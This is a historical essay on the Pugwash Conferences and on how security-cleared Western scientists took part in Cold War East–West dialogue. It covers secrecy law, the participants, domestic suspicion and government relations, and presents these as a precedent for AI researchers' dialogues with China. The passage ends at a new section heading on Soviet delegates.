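# Cold War weapons scientists, Pugwash and East–West exchange as a precedent for AI dialogues with China

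## Pugwash, security clearances and unofficial diplomacy

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957, are private meetings at which scientists from rival states discuss nuclear weapons, arms control and the prevention of war. Some of the Western scientists who met Soviet colleagues there during the Cold War held nuclear secrets or had once held them. The conferences' record bears on the so far hypothetical question of whether AI researchers in the West could still talk usefully to their counterparts in China if they became government staff with security clearances.

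### The manifesto and the first meeting

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and the explosion was much larger than its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The crew developed radiation sickness and one died. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, analysed a Japanese colleague's measurements from the boat. He concluded that the bomb had three stages (fission, fusion, then fission again) and so produced far more contamination than officially acknowledged. Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, recalled that the British government tried to stop him from publishing this, but that he published it anyway.

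He also told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who drafted a statement for eminent scientists to sign. Einstein signed it days before he died. Russell read out the statement, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, nine of them already Nobel laureates, warned that the survival of the human species was in doubt and called on scientists to meet and discuss what to do. Russell had wanted a politically balanced list, but the Soviet and Chinese scientists he approached did not sign, and Leopold Infeld of Poland was the only signatory from a communist country.

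The organisers first planned to hold the conference in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956 prevented this. Instead, 22 participants from ten countries met in July 1957 at Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Seven came from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. About 70 per cent were physicists, and several had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Another physicist, Eric Burhop, also attended, but the organisers listed him as staff because Russell feared that his far-left reputation would harm the project.

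They thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. It did not, and Rotblat credited the participants' scientific training and their confidence in one another's published work. What they agreed on suggests a narrower explanation. Soviet and Western estimates of radiation hazards seemed to diverge, but the participants soon found that the difference lay in method, and they agreed on a common text. On the international control of nuclear weapons, they only produced a list of items for future debate.

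### Cyrus Eaton's money

Cyrus Eaton, a steel and railway magnate from Cleveland who was born in Pugwash, hosted the conference there. He had offered to pay for a conference within days of the manifesto, but Russell accepted only after the Indian plan collapsed. Eaton paid the whole cost of three of the first five conferences. For the one held in Austria in September 1958, *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) found that he gave $10,000 of the $24,000 the organisers raised for American travel. His office's help mattered almost as much as his money. His assistant Betty Royon and her secretaries worked through the night to have each day's proceedings ready by morning, and at the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec, they got through nearly 1,000 pages. The scientists tried to manage without her at Baden in 1959, and Rotblat judged that poor organisation had made that conference less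 effective.

Eaton also promoted his own views on foreign policy. He exchanged letters and livestock with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for American recognition of communist China, and talked publicly about the Lac Beauport conference although the organisers had decided to release no documents from it. Newspapers took his opinions for those of the scientists. In September 1960 a wire report quoted him on the next session of "his" conference. Three American organisers, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, the geneticist Bentley Glass and the chemist Harrison Brown, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided their content, and that in future he would come only as a guest. Their Soviet colleagues, whom Eaton did not embarrass, had argued for a milder reply.

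Sachse traces the break to the Americans' fear for their reputations at home, and the fear was reasonable. In May 1961 a Senate subcommittee published a study alleging that communists had exploited the conferences, with twelve pages on Eaton alone. A scientist who wanted a hearing in Washington could not risk looking like the client of a man the press called Khrushchev's favourite capitalist. During the 1960s the host country's science academy took over the cost of each conference. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that this arrangement was also political, since in several countries the scientific institutions acted as go-betweens for scientists and their governments.

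### How the meetings worked

Before leaving Nova Scotia, the participants set up a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. The committee met in London that December to decide what kind of meeting to hold. *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001) describes three options: large assemblies that would issue resolutions to the world, smaller conferences where scientists could clarify their own thinking, and even smaller meetings on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. Russell favoured the large assemblies. Leo Szilard, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and attended as a non-member, argued vehemently for the smallest meetings. After two days the committee largely abandoned the idea of mass meetings and kept both smaller formats,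 which in time became an annual conference and a series of workshops for 25 to 30 people around one table.

Pugwash had no written constitution or formal membership and ran by custom. The Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, and participants represented only themselves. Conferences were closed to the press. After each one, the organisers issued a short statement of findings and recommendations and sent the proceedings to heads of state. From 1958 the committee encouraged scientists to form national groups, which followed nuclear matters in their own countries and reported to London. Ten groups existed by 1962, and twelve more by 1967. Attendance at the main conference rose from 22 in 1957 to 175 in 1962.

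Rotblat insisted that the organisers closed the meetings to encourage frankness, not to hide secrets. People offered half-baked ideas in private that they would not have shared in front of reporters. Participants with security clearances had a duty to their governments not to discuss classified matters in these sessions, as anywhere else.

Once Western governments stopped suspecting Pugwash of being a Soviet front, they tried to gain some control over its invitations. Rotblat later found a letter in which a senior British Foreign Office official complained of the difficulty of getting him "to pay any attention to what we think". The Soviet state had much more control over the choice of Soviet participants.

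### Clearances and Restricted Data

A security clearance is a government's decision that a particular person may see secret information. Holders must keep what they learn secret, even after they leave the job. While the clearance lasts, they must also report certain things to the authorities, including contacts with foreigners.

Most military and diplomatic information becomes secret only when an American official classifies it, under rules that the president sets by executive order. Nuclear information falls under the Atomic Energy Act, which defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Anything that fits this definition is secret from the moment it exists, without any action by an official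 and no matter who produces it, unless the government has declassified it. The usual term for this is "born classified", which appears in an online guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The Manhattan Project already treated all atomic information as secret at birth, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, and officials gave little thought to principles until they considered releasing some of it around the end of the war. Congress then carried the wartime controls over into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the whole field from the Army to a civilian commission. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes that law and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to have set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons and hoped to keep it. The reasoning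 behind secrecy at birth was that a single unreviewed paper might give the monopoly away, so information had to stay secret unless officials released it.

Rotblat's deduction about the Bikini bomb shows how wide the definition of Restricted Data is. He worked in London from measurements of the dust on a fishing boat, and was not subject to American law. Under the wording of the Act, a physicist in Chicago who reasoned in the same way from the same numbers would have produced Restricted Data. However, according to the Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010), most of the classified information that a government employee is likely to meet from day to day is the ordinary kind, which an official has chosen to classify, rather than Restricted Data.

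Scientists held nuclear clearances in two quite different situations. Cleared consultants have posts at a university or a company and advise the government part-time. Their salaries and students do not depend on the clearance, and they can go back to teaching if the government withdraws it. Weapons-laboratory employees do classified work full-time at places such as Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. They need the clearance to do their jobs, their employer has a say in whom they meet abroad, and most of what a foreign colleague would like to hear from them is secret.

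The most influential security-cleared Americans at Pugwash in the 1960s were consultants. Several of them could take ideas to the president through the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), the White House panel of scientists formed in 1957. Weapons-laboratory staff did not meet their Soviet counterparts in significant numbers until the late 1980s, when they did so under government authority.

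### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Scholars of diplomacy classify such contacts by who takes part. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010) defines Track 1 as formal talks, typically among senior political and military leaders, on ceasefires, treaties and similar matters. Track 2 is unofficial dialogue between private individuals, meant to build relationships and produce new ideas that official negotiators may use. A Princeton University research group, following the work of Joseph Montville, stresses that Track 2 participants can explore solutions without having to bargain for advantage. Track 1.5 brings together non-officials and officials acting in a private capacity, on what the Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* calls neutral ground. Burgess and Burgess warn that usage of these terms varies and that practitioners cross the boundaries between tracks whenever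 it seems likely to help.

Pugwash was formally Track 2 diplomacy. But as early as 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, whom Kraft and colleagues cite, doubted that it always qualified as non-governmental, because the communist states sent official delegations. The status of Western participants was ambiguous too. The rules treated a professor who advised the White House on missiles as a private person, but a Soviet scientist can hardly have seen him that way, and his White House connection was part of his value as a contact.

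Pugwash was one of several channels for East–West exchange. In 1955, under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative, scientists from East and West held a large official conference in Geneva on the civil uses of atomic energy, which set a precedent for later East–West meetings. The Dartmouth Conferences, named after the American college where they began in 1960, brought together prominent Soviet and American citizens from many professions. The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller circle that grew out of Pugwash in the 1960s, concentrated on bilateral arms control. The American and Soviet academies of sciences exchanged researchers from 1959 and added regular talks on international security in the 1980s.

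### The treaties

In 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee divided its Peace Prize between Pugwash and Rotblat for their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics" and eventually to eliminate those arms. The citation names no treaty. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, on the Nobel Prize website, does list treaties, but Pugwash wrote it and claims only "useful background roles" in laying the groundwork. Rotblat gave a longer list in 1998. The two lists combined are as follows.

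| Agreement | Year | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | 1967 | Latin America as a zone free of nuclear weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Ban on the acquisition of nuclear weapons by further states |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Limits on American and Soviet missile defences |
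| SALT I | 1972 | Limits on American and Soviet long-range missile launchers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Ban on developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Elimination of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of middle range |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | Ceilings on tanks, artillery and aircraft |
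| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Ban on chemical weapons, with destruction of existing stocks |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Ban on all nuclear explosions; not in force |

Only the organisation's text mentions SALT I, and only Rotblat's mentions the agreements of 1967, 1990 and 1996. Rotblat conceded that other private groups had worked towards the same treaties and that it is hard to say how much credit any one group deserves. His strongest evidence is a statement by Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British cabinet during the test-ban negotiations, who said that pressure from Pugwash had "played a real part in pushing us along". Zuckerman's direct involvement gives his statement considerable weight, but he made it at a public meeting nearly thirty years later, and a document from 1963 would be stronger evidence.

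Historians disagree about how much more Pugwash achieved. Matthew Evangelista, who wrote the standard study of its influence in the Soviet Union, credits it with helping to prepare the ABM and INF treaties. Some critics have portrayed Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues write that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly. Many of the documents that could settle the matter are still classified, and an adviser who heard an idea from a Russian over dinner at a conference had little reason to record its source when he proposed it to his minister.

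## How cleared Western scientists took part, and what it cost them

Invitations to Pugwash came from other scientists. National groups proposed names, and the Continuing Committee, which had nine members by 1959 (Pugwash Continuing Committee, 1959), made the final choice. Rabinowitch, Glass and Brown at first proposed the American names. From 1961 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society near Boston, steered American participation (Boyd, 2022, *From the Archives*). Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on the Manhattan Project, ran the Academy's Pugwash committee and sought funding.

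Other institutions tried to influence who took part. The Americans asked the Ford Foundation to help pay for the 1961 conferences at Stowe, Vermont. According to *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, by the historian Paul Rubinson (2020), Ford's representatives apparently wanted to replace Rabinowitch with more "reliable" people, such as the Harvard chemist Paul Doty. The committee changed nothing and got the money, though Ford later preferred other causes for a time. Foreign scientists also needed visas to attend meetings in the United States. In 1952 American officials refused one to the French scientist Michel Magat because of what he called his "pacifist activities", and in 1958 they delayed his visa so long that he missed a meeting where he was due to speak. He asked Rabinowitch whether it was proper to hold international conferences in such a country. After Stowe, Pugwash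 did not meet in the United States again until 1970.

### Secrecy law and the Oppenheimer hearing

An American with a clearance was free to accept an invitation to Pugwash, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 punished disclosure and did not stop anyone from meeting foreigners. Passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could bring up to twenty years in prison or, if the jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death. Someone who only had reason to believe that the data would help a foreign state faced up to ten years. Present and former employees and contractors could also be fined for knowingly disclosing Restricted Data to any unauthorised person. This rule still applied to many of the older Americans at Pugwash, who had left secret work in 1945. Since Restricted Data is classified from the moment it is created, even sharing a calculation done at the conference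 table could in principle break the law.

British participants came under the Official Secrets Act of 1911. Section 2 made it an offence for current or former Crown servants, and for government contractors, to disclose any official information without authority, whether or not it was secret. As written, this was broader than the American law because it covered routine ministry files as well as the physics of the bomb, but it did not cover ideas that a scientist had worked out himself outside government service.

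The statutes dealt with what a scientist said, but a clearance also depended on whom he knew, as J. Robert Oppenheimer's case had shown American physicists. Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos during the war. By 1953 he was head of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, which suspended his clearance that December. A three-man board heard the case in the spring of 1954. The charges covered his left-wing friends of the 1930s and his advice against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They also covered a wartime conversation in which a friend had mentioned a way of passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had reported the approach late and had invented parts of the story. The board found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by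 four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, attributes the end of Oppenheimer's advisory career to his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The commission's majority instead cited defects of character and his associations, but colleagues could reasonably fear being judged on all three. Oppenheimer's judges thought him loyal, yet he lost his standing over old acquaintances and an untruthful report of a contact. Anyone who went to Pugwash would come home with a week of new contacts to report. Because Oppenheimer was a consultant, he kept his post and salary in Princeton, but the government stopped asking him for advice.

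### Briefings, conversations and reports

The State Department sent no representative to the conferences, but it talked to some of the American participants beforehand. British diplomats learned in 1965 that the Americans briefed participants "discreetly" and wanted to be able to "disown the conclusions" of a bad meeting. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Feld that the conferences could serve as "informal sounding boards" for ideas that officials were discussing but had not yet adopted. Officials could learn how Moscow would react to a proposal without formally making it. Weinberg thought this was the best use of Pugwash.

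Donald Brennan, an arms-control analyst at the Hudson Institute near New York, recorded how such conversations went. He attended both conferences held in England in the late summer of 1962, one of about 50 people in Cambridge and one of about 200 in London. *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) covers only private talks in which he took part.

Western governments wanted inspectors to search the Soviet Union for hidden weapons. Soviet delegates replied that the inspectors would also discover where the declared missiles stood, and so where to aim. Brennan's answer was to combine mobile missiles with delayed reports. If the missiles move about on vehicles at speed *v*, and both sides agree to delay the inspectors' reports by a time *t*, then when a report reaches the inspector's capital, the missile may be anywhere within a distance *vt* of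 where the inspector saw it. If that distance is much larger than the radius within which an attacking warhead would destroy the missile, the inspection has added very little to its danger. A launcher that travels at 30 kilometres an hour could be 180 kilometres away after a delay of six hours. The inspectors could still count the weapons, which is all that verifying numbers requires.

This argument needs only a hypothetical speed, delay and radius, and describes no actual missile. Using hypothetical values let a careful speaker stay within unclassified physics and still say something of military interest. Brennan first explained the scheme over lunch to Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general who wrote on strategy, with the Harvard economist Wassily Leontief as interpreter. Talensky did not seem to grasp the point, but he took the scratch paper with him. Two other Russians also missed its relevance.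 Lev Artsimovich, a physicist who was said to run Soviet research on fusion power, understood it at the second attempt, called it ingenious but not very important, and pocketed the sketches with a grin.

Brennan kept to the principle again when the subject was coded locks for nuclear weapons. Artsimovich did not ask whether Western forces were fitting such devices, and Brennan did not volunteer the information. Both men were being tactful, and probably prudent too, because a question about real weapons would have obliged Brennan to refuse to answer and perhaps to report the question.

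Officials could also use participants as couriers. In August 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, gave a public speech on accidental war in which he took Soviet security worries unusually seriously. Howard Margolis, in the office of the secretary of defence, had copies flown to the London conference, where Brennan and Leontief gave them to most of the Soviet participants who read English. One of them said he could agree with at least 60 per cent of it and promised to have it translated. The speech was already public, so nobody disclosed anything by sharing it, but the Pentagon had found a way to get a text to senior Soviet scientists without going through an embassy.

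Participants reported back afterwards, in no fixed form. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on PSAC, went straight from Lac Beauport in 1958 to the committee and the president with his views on a test ban, and he reported to the State Department after the Moscow conference of 1960. Feld routinely sent the department the papers and statements of each conference. Brennan wrote up his notes at once, showed them to a few colleagues, and circulated them a little more widely the following May. Besides arguments about arms control, he passed on a conjecture that Artsimovich had been the Soviet counterpart of Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, and he tried to work out from his listeners' blank faces whether Soviet weapons had coded locks.

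Brennan also suspected that the Russians expected such reports. When General Talensky remarked that the Soviet Union now had plenty of mobile weapons, Brennan noted that he might have chosen his words for the memorandum's readers. The notes would have interested an intelligence officer, and there is no reason to think that Soviet participants reported home on different things.

Some of the reporting was public. Advisers could express the same views in public as in Washington, provided they left out what they had learned there. In November 1962 seven Harvard and MIT professors described the recent conferences to an audience of almost a hundred at Harvard. The student reporter Bevard (1962) records in *Faculty Group Speaks on Consequences of* that the biologist Matthew Meselson explained the Soviet attitude to inspection by saying the Russians thought their secrecy made up for the American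 lead in missile numbers.

### Who went

Pugwash is commonly thought to have drawn cleared consultants and former weapons scientists, but very few serving employees of the weapons laboratories. Participant lists for six conferences between 1957 and 1963 allow a rough test. Four are in the papers filed with the Pugwash Conferences' *Participants in Third Pugwash Conference of Nuclear Scientists* (1958), Brennan attached the Cambridge list to his notes, and the sixth is the Pugwash Conferences' *Final List of Members of the Conference* (1963) from Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia. The lists give addresses and employers at most, never clearances, so the third column of the table below is based on each person's known posts. Those for whom only wartime work is known may have held a clearance later as well.

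| Scientist | Employer at the time | Access to nuclear secrets | On the lists for | Line into government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome Wiesner | MIT | As White House adviser | Lac Beauport 1958, Moscow 1960 | PSAC; Kennedy's science adviser from 1961 |
| Paul Doty | Harvard | As government adviser | Pugwash 1957, Moscow 1960, Cambridge 1962, Dubrovnik 1963 | PSAC |
| Bernard Feld | MIT | Manhattan Project | Kitzbühel 1958, Moscow 1960, Cambridge 1962, Dubrovnik 1963 | Reports to the State Department |
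| Leo Szilard | University of Chicago | Manhattan Project | All six | No official post |
| Eugene Rabinowitch | University of Illinois | Manhattan Project | All six | Visits and letters to officials |
| Alvin Weinberg | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | As serving director | Kitzbühel 1958 | Atomic Energy Commission |
| Richard Garwin | IBM | As consultant to Los Alamos and the White House | None of the six; a veteran participant by 1967 | PSAC |
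| Joseph Rotblat | St Bartholomew's Hospital, London | Los Alamos, until 1944 | All six | Foreign Office, on wary terms |
| Rudolf Peierls | University of Birmingham | Los Alamos, during the war | Moscow 1960, Cambridge 1962 | Informal contacts |
| John Cockcroft | Churchill College, Cambridge | Former head of the Harwell atomic laboratory | Cambridge 1962, Dubrovnik 1963 | Member of the UK Atomic Energy Authority |
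| William Penney | UK Atomic Energy Authority | Led the design of the first British bomb | Cambridge 1962 | Deputy chairman of the authority |
| Francis Perrin | French Atomic Energy Commission | As its serving high commissioner | Cambridge 1962, Dubrovnik 1963 | The commission itself |

The claim holds up well for the Americans. All thirteen who went to Dubrovnik in 1963 gave a university as their address. None of the twenty at the 1958 Austrian conference, which opened in Kitzbühel, gave Los Alamos or Livermore. The closest to counterexamples are William Davidon of Argonne, Harry Palevsky of Brookhaven and Weinberg, whose address was in Oak Ridge. These laboratories belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission and did some secret work, but they did not design weapons. The lists for Moscow and Cambridge contain only names, so a little-known employee of a weapons laboratory could have gone unnoticed.

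Some of the Europeans who attended were full-time public servants with current secrets, rather than professors who advised on the side. Penney had built the British bomb, and in 1962 he was second in command of the authority that ran the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Perrin held the highest scientific post in the agency that had produced the French bomb two years earlier. Solly Zuckerman, then the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence in London, came to Cambridge as an observer. All three helped to run the bodies that would otherwise have had to decide whether they could go. A junior designer at Aldermaston had no such position, and none is identifiable on the lists.

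Almost no American weapons designers took part, but the rules may not have been the reason. Rubinson points out that many of them believed deterrence offered the best hope of winning the Cold War, and those who followed Teller considered arms control a form of appeasement. Some presumably did not want to go, and others may not have been invited because the organisers knew mostly university people. Whatever the reasons, the Soviet participants heard little from the Americans who designed the weapons under discussion.

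Szilard thought his distance from secrets was an advantage. In August 1963 he gave the Senate a statement on the test ban, which he also circulated among the Pugwash Conferences papers at Dubrovnik. He said he was writing as a citizen with no special knowledge of the bomb to offer, and that his political judgement was not clouded by too much inside information. But Kennedy's officials had little use for him without current knowledge, and relied instead on Wiesner, who had it.

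### Suspicion at home

Many scientists opposed the conferences or were indifferent to them. Rubinson reports the results of questionnaires that the organisers sent out around 1958–59. Of the 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who answered Rabinowitch, 13 opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions and doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. Rotblat surveyed scientists in Western countries, and only 20 per cent replied. He wrote again to the British ones to ask why they had not replied, this time enclosing a stamped envelope, and 90 per cent responded. He estimated that 48 per cent of British scientists favoured Pugwash, 27 per cent opposed it and 25 per cent were indifferent.

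| Reason for not answering the first questionnaire | Share |
|---|---|
| Had mislaid it | 18% |
| Did not wish to be involved in anything political | 17.5% |
| Never answered questionnaires, on principle | 15% |
| Disagreed with "the Pugwash ideas" | 7.5% |
| Disapproved of the committee members' views | 2% |
| Disliked the name Pugwash | 1.5% |

Rotblat was pleased with these figures. Rubinson sees unease in them and suspects that the left-wing reputations of Eaton, the chemist Linus Pauling and others contributed to it. That reading goes beyond what the answers show. Fewer than one in ten objected to the ideas or the people, and a wish to stay out of politics does not necessarily mean fear of communists. Still, although the movement claimed to speak with the authority of science, just under half of the scientists in the country where it had its office supported it.

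Pugwash fared no better with Eisenhower's second science adviser, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, who had run the explosives work at Los Alamos during the war. Rabinowitch visited him in March 1960 and gave him what Kistiakowsky described in his diary as a hard sell. Kistiakowsky replied that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences".

The Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee was openly hostile. In June 1960 it ordered Pauling to name the people who had helped him collect 11,021 scientists' signatures against nuclear tests. According to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, he was willing to name only the Americans he had asked. The following May the subcommittee published a 139-page staff study, *Pugwash conferences* (1961). Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, was the study's chief promoter. Its first conclusion, which the Federation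 reprinted for its members, was that people with a significant record of support for communist causes had helped start the meetings.

Dodd mainly argued that the two sides were mismatched. He said Western scientists came as individuals with their own opinions, while their communist colleagues came as a disciplined delegation, captive to a dogma and charged with steering the conference to suit Soviet policy. In his view, the Westerners sometimes argued strongly but could not compete, and so ended up signing propaganda. Rubinson dismisses the study as a smear that relied on friendly articles in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*. The sources were poor, but Dodd's argument does not depend on them.

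The criticism returned in 1963 with better evidence. The Soviet Union had ended a three-year pause in testing in September 1961. At the 1963 hearings on the test-ban treaty, conservative senators said that the Soviet scientists who talked to Wiesner in Moscow had lied to him while their government planned new tests. Those scientists may or may not have known of any plans, but someone who relied on private assurances had no way to tell an honest colleague from a misinformed one.

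Several participants had seen this problem for themselves. Walt Rostow, an economic historian at MIT, was in Moscow in 1960, shortly before he joined the Kennedy administration. In a broadcast discussion afterwards (the transcript is kept with the Pugwash Conferences' participant lists), he said that there was certainly propaganda and that nobody could tell how much the views he had heard influenced Soviet policy. He still wanted more American missiles that could survive a surprise attack, and larger conventional forces. He advised the new administration to draw up disarmament proposals it could accept and put them forward to find out how serious the Russians were. Rostow was hardly a dupe, since he accepted the critics' premise about Soviet delegations and saw it as a reason to negotiate.

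Others doubted that influence ran in the direction Dodd feared. The sociologist Metta Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, argues that the West influenced the East more than the reverse, because Soviet leaders listened to some of their scientists, while Western professors had less political weight than mass movements at home. Consistent with this, Brennan's notes record that most of the Soviet participants he met did not know the Western literature on strategy, and that they left with his sketches. Ruth Adams, an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* who helped run the conferences from the start, rejected the word "peaceniks" for the participants. In an interview printed in Adams (2003), *Reflections 1957-2003*, she said that they used Cold War rhetoric to find a way out of the Cold War, and that Szilard avoided the standard phrase for total disarmament because it marked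 the speaker as a communist "stooge".

The critics had a stronger case about the public statements. Weinberg, who wished Pugwash well, warned Feld in January 1965 that at one conference the Russians had presented their viewpoint "relentlessly and skillfully" and insisted on their own wording. Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, wrote in 1967 that Soviet denunciations might give Pugwash the reputation of a communist front. He suggested keeping the speeches to a plenary session so that the working groups, where he found the most useful exchanges, could concentrate on their prepared papers. When a group has to agree on a text by the last afternoon, its most stubborn members have an advantage. The Soviet advantage was much harder to see in private conversation, where nobody had to agree on anything.

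Feld answered that propaganda points of this sort mattered little compared with access to some of the best minds and most influential scientists in Eastern Europe. He may have been right, but they hurt the group's credibility in Washington, where the State Department decided how much of it remained.

### The charge of CIA control

Others suspected that the American group was controlled by its government. In 1962 Wayland Young, Pugwash's publicity officer in London, asked whether an American publisher would expose a planned Pugwash journal to political pressure. In 1966 Eaton complained in a letter to American participants about an aggressively anti-communist faction, some of it linked to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Pauling claimed, without evidence, that Pugwash had taken $100,000 from the agency in 1961.

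These accusations became much more dangerous in February 1967, when the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had for years secretly funded student, academic, labour and other organisations through front foundations. Feld assured his colleagues that no such money had reached them, even by accident. He wrote that the fronts were among the foundations that had turned them down, and joked that the CIA must have considered the group "too unreliable or too ineffectual for support". Rabinowitch was less certain. He recalled that the committee might have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, one of the CIA's channels, though perhaps before the fund took on that role. The physicist Alexander Rich mentioned that the committee had once turned away a would-be participant because he was reportedly on the CIA's payroll.

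Rubinson finds no sign that the CIA ran Pugwash, but he shows that Western governments hoped to use it. Before the 1963 Dubrovnik conference, the British Foreign Office asked who the American participants were and whether Washington planned to plant official views there. The British embassy replied that the Americans were very relaxed about the conference, and hoped that the scientists would leave disarmament, which the conferences existed to discuss, for "non-controversial subjects" such as aid to poor countries.

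The American group's leaders shrugged off the charge of communist influence and spent far more effort on staying clear of the CIA. This made some sense, because a participant known to serve American intelligence would have been useless in Moscow, where the Russians had to believe that they were talking to private persons. But a participant with a reputation for being soft on the Soviets lost his usefulness in Washington, and the same people had to satisfy both audiences. Each precaution against one suspicion strengthened the other. Feld welcomed advice from the State Department, yet he wrote that he would be very disturbed if the department began to treat Pugwash as a front for official policy.

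Independence also left the group short of funds. After it stopped taking Eaton's money, it asked about thirty foundations for help in 1963. By Feld's count, fifteen of these requests were "flops", and seven of the nine then undecided later failed too. The leaders thought they needed $50,000 a year and in most years managed on about half. They spent $17,666 between April 1963 and May 1964, about $11,000 of it on travel. In 1965 Feld reported that most of the old supporters were giving to civil rights instead.

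### Johnson withdraws his favour

Kennedy had sent greetings to the conferences, and Lyndon Johnson did the same for the one in India in January 1964. On 13 September 1964 Doty and Wiesner cabled from the next conference, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, to ask for another message. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, refused, replying that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of a "repeated official blessing from on high".

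The real reason was in a handwritten note to Bundy from a State Department official, who warned that a greeting might hurt the president in an election year because of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". Rubinson doubts that the danger was serious, since he found no mention of Pugwash in the *Congressional Record* for 1963 or 1964 and Johnson won by a landslide. But the *Record* covers only what members said on the floor. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), a second staff study on Soviet attempts to influence the conferences, describes the movement as it stood in October 1964. Dodd's staff were therefore probably working on Pugwash when Bundy sent his reply. There is no evidence that the White House knew of their work, but Johnson had known Dodd since they served together in the Senate, and once said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused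 him of being soft on communism.

The Continuing Committee mentioned in a press release on the Karlovy Vary conference that one working group had unanimously opposed the multilateral force, an American plan for a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from several NATO countries. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior expert on Soviet affairs, wrote to Feld that the conference had given a one-sided endorsement to Soviet policies, and that he now doubted the usefulness of the whole exercise. Herbert Scoville of the government's arms-control agency made much the same complaint. Feld privately called Thompson's letter unfair and close to paranoid. Glass protested that the Russians had not manipulated anyone, since many Americans also disliked the plan. The physical chemist Franklin Long of Cornell conceded that the text was "rather hard on the American position", but did not think the matter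 serious.

Feld believed the next conference, in Venice in 1965, was a test. He took more of an "establishment" line there than he liked, and he wished the Soviet participants would consider the political trouble Americans faced at home. Thompson still complained again, and threatened that the government would stop viewing such meetings sympathetically. The president did not relent either, and sent no greeting to the conference in Addis Ababa that winter, although its subject, science in poor countries, was the kind of harmless topic his officials had once recommended.

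Thompson's letter reached Feld in December 1964, almost three months after Bundy's refusal, so better conduct at Karlovy Vary would not have secured the greeting. Johnson's dislike extended well beyond Pugwash. He wanted scientists to work on his domestic programmes and resented their advice on foreign policy, and he stopped paying attention to PSAC as well as the conferences. The Vietnam War then turned many scientists against him, and by the late 1960s Pugwash was demanding an American withdrawal in its statements.

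Pugwash's London office said in a 1995 text that ideas from the meetings "tend to penetrate quickly" to policy-makers because so many participants advise governments or have held high office (quoted in Gottstein and Matz 2007, *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*). This influence therefore depended on particular people, and lasted as long as a president wished to hear from them. Détente weakened it further. Feld said in 1981 that once officials of the two superpowers met regularly, Pugwash seemed "less and less interesting" because there were so many other channels. In 1967 Garwin judged that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", apart from educating some very important people. Wiesner, who was one of those people, worked in the White House until early 1964. That September he cabled it from Karlovy Vary to ask for a greeting, but did not receive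 one.

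## How the Soviet state chose and controlled its delegates

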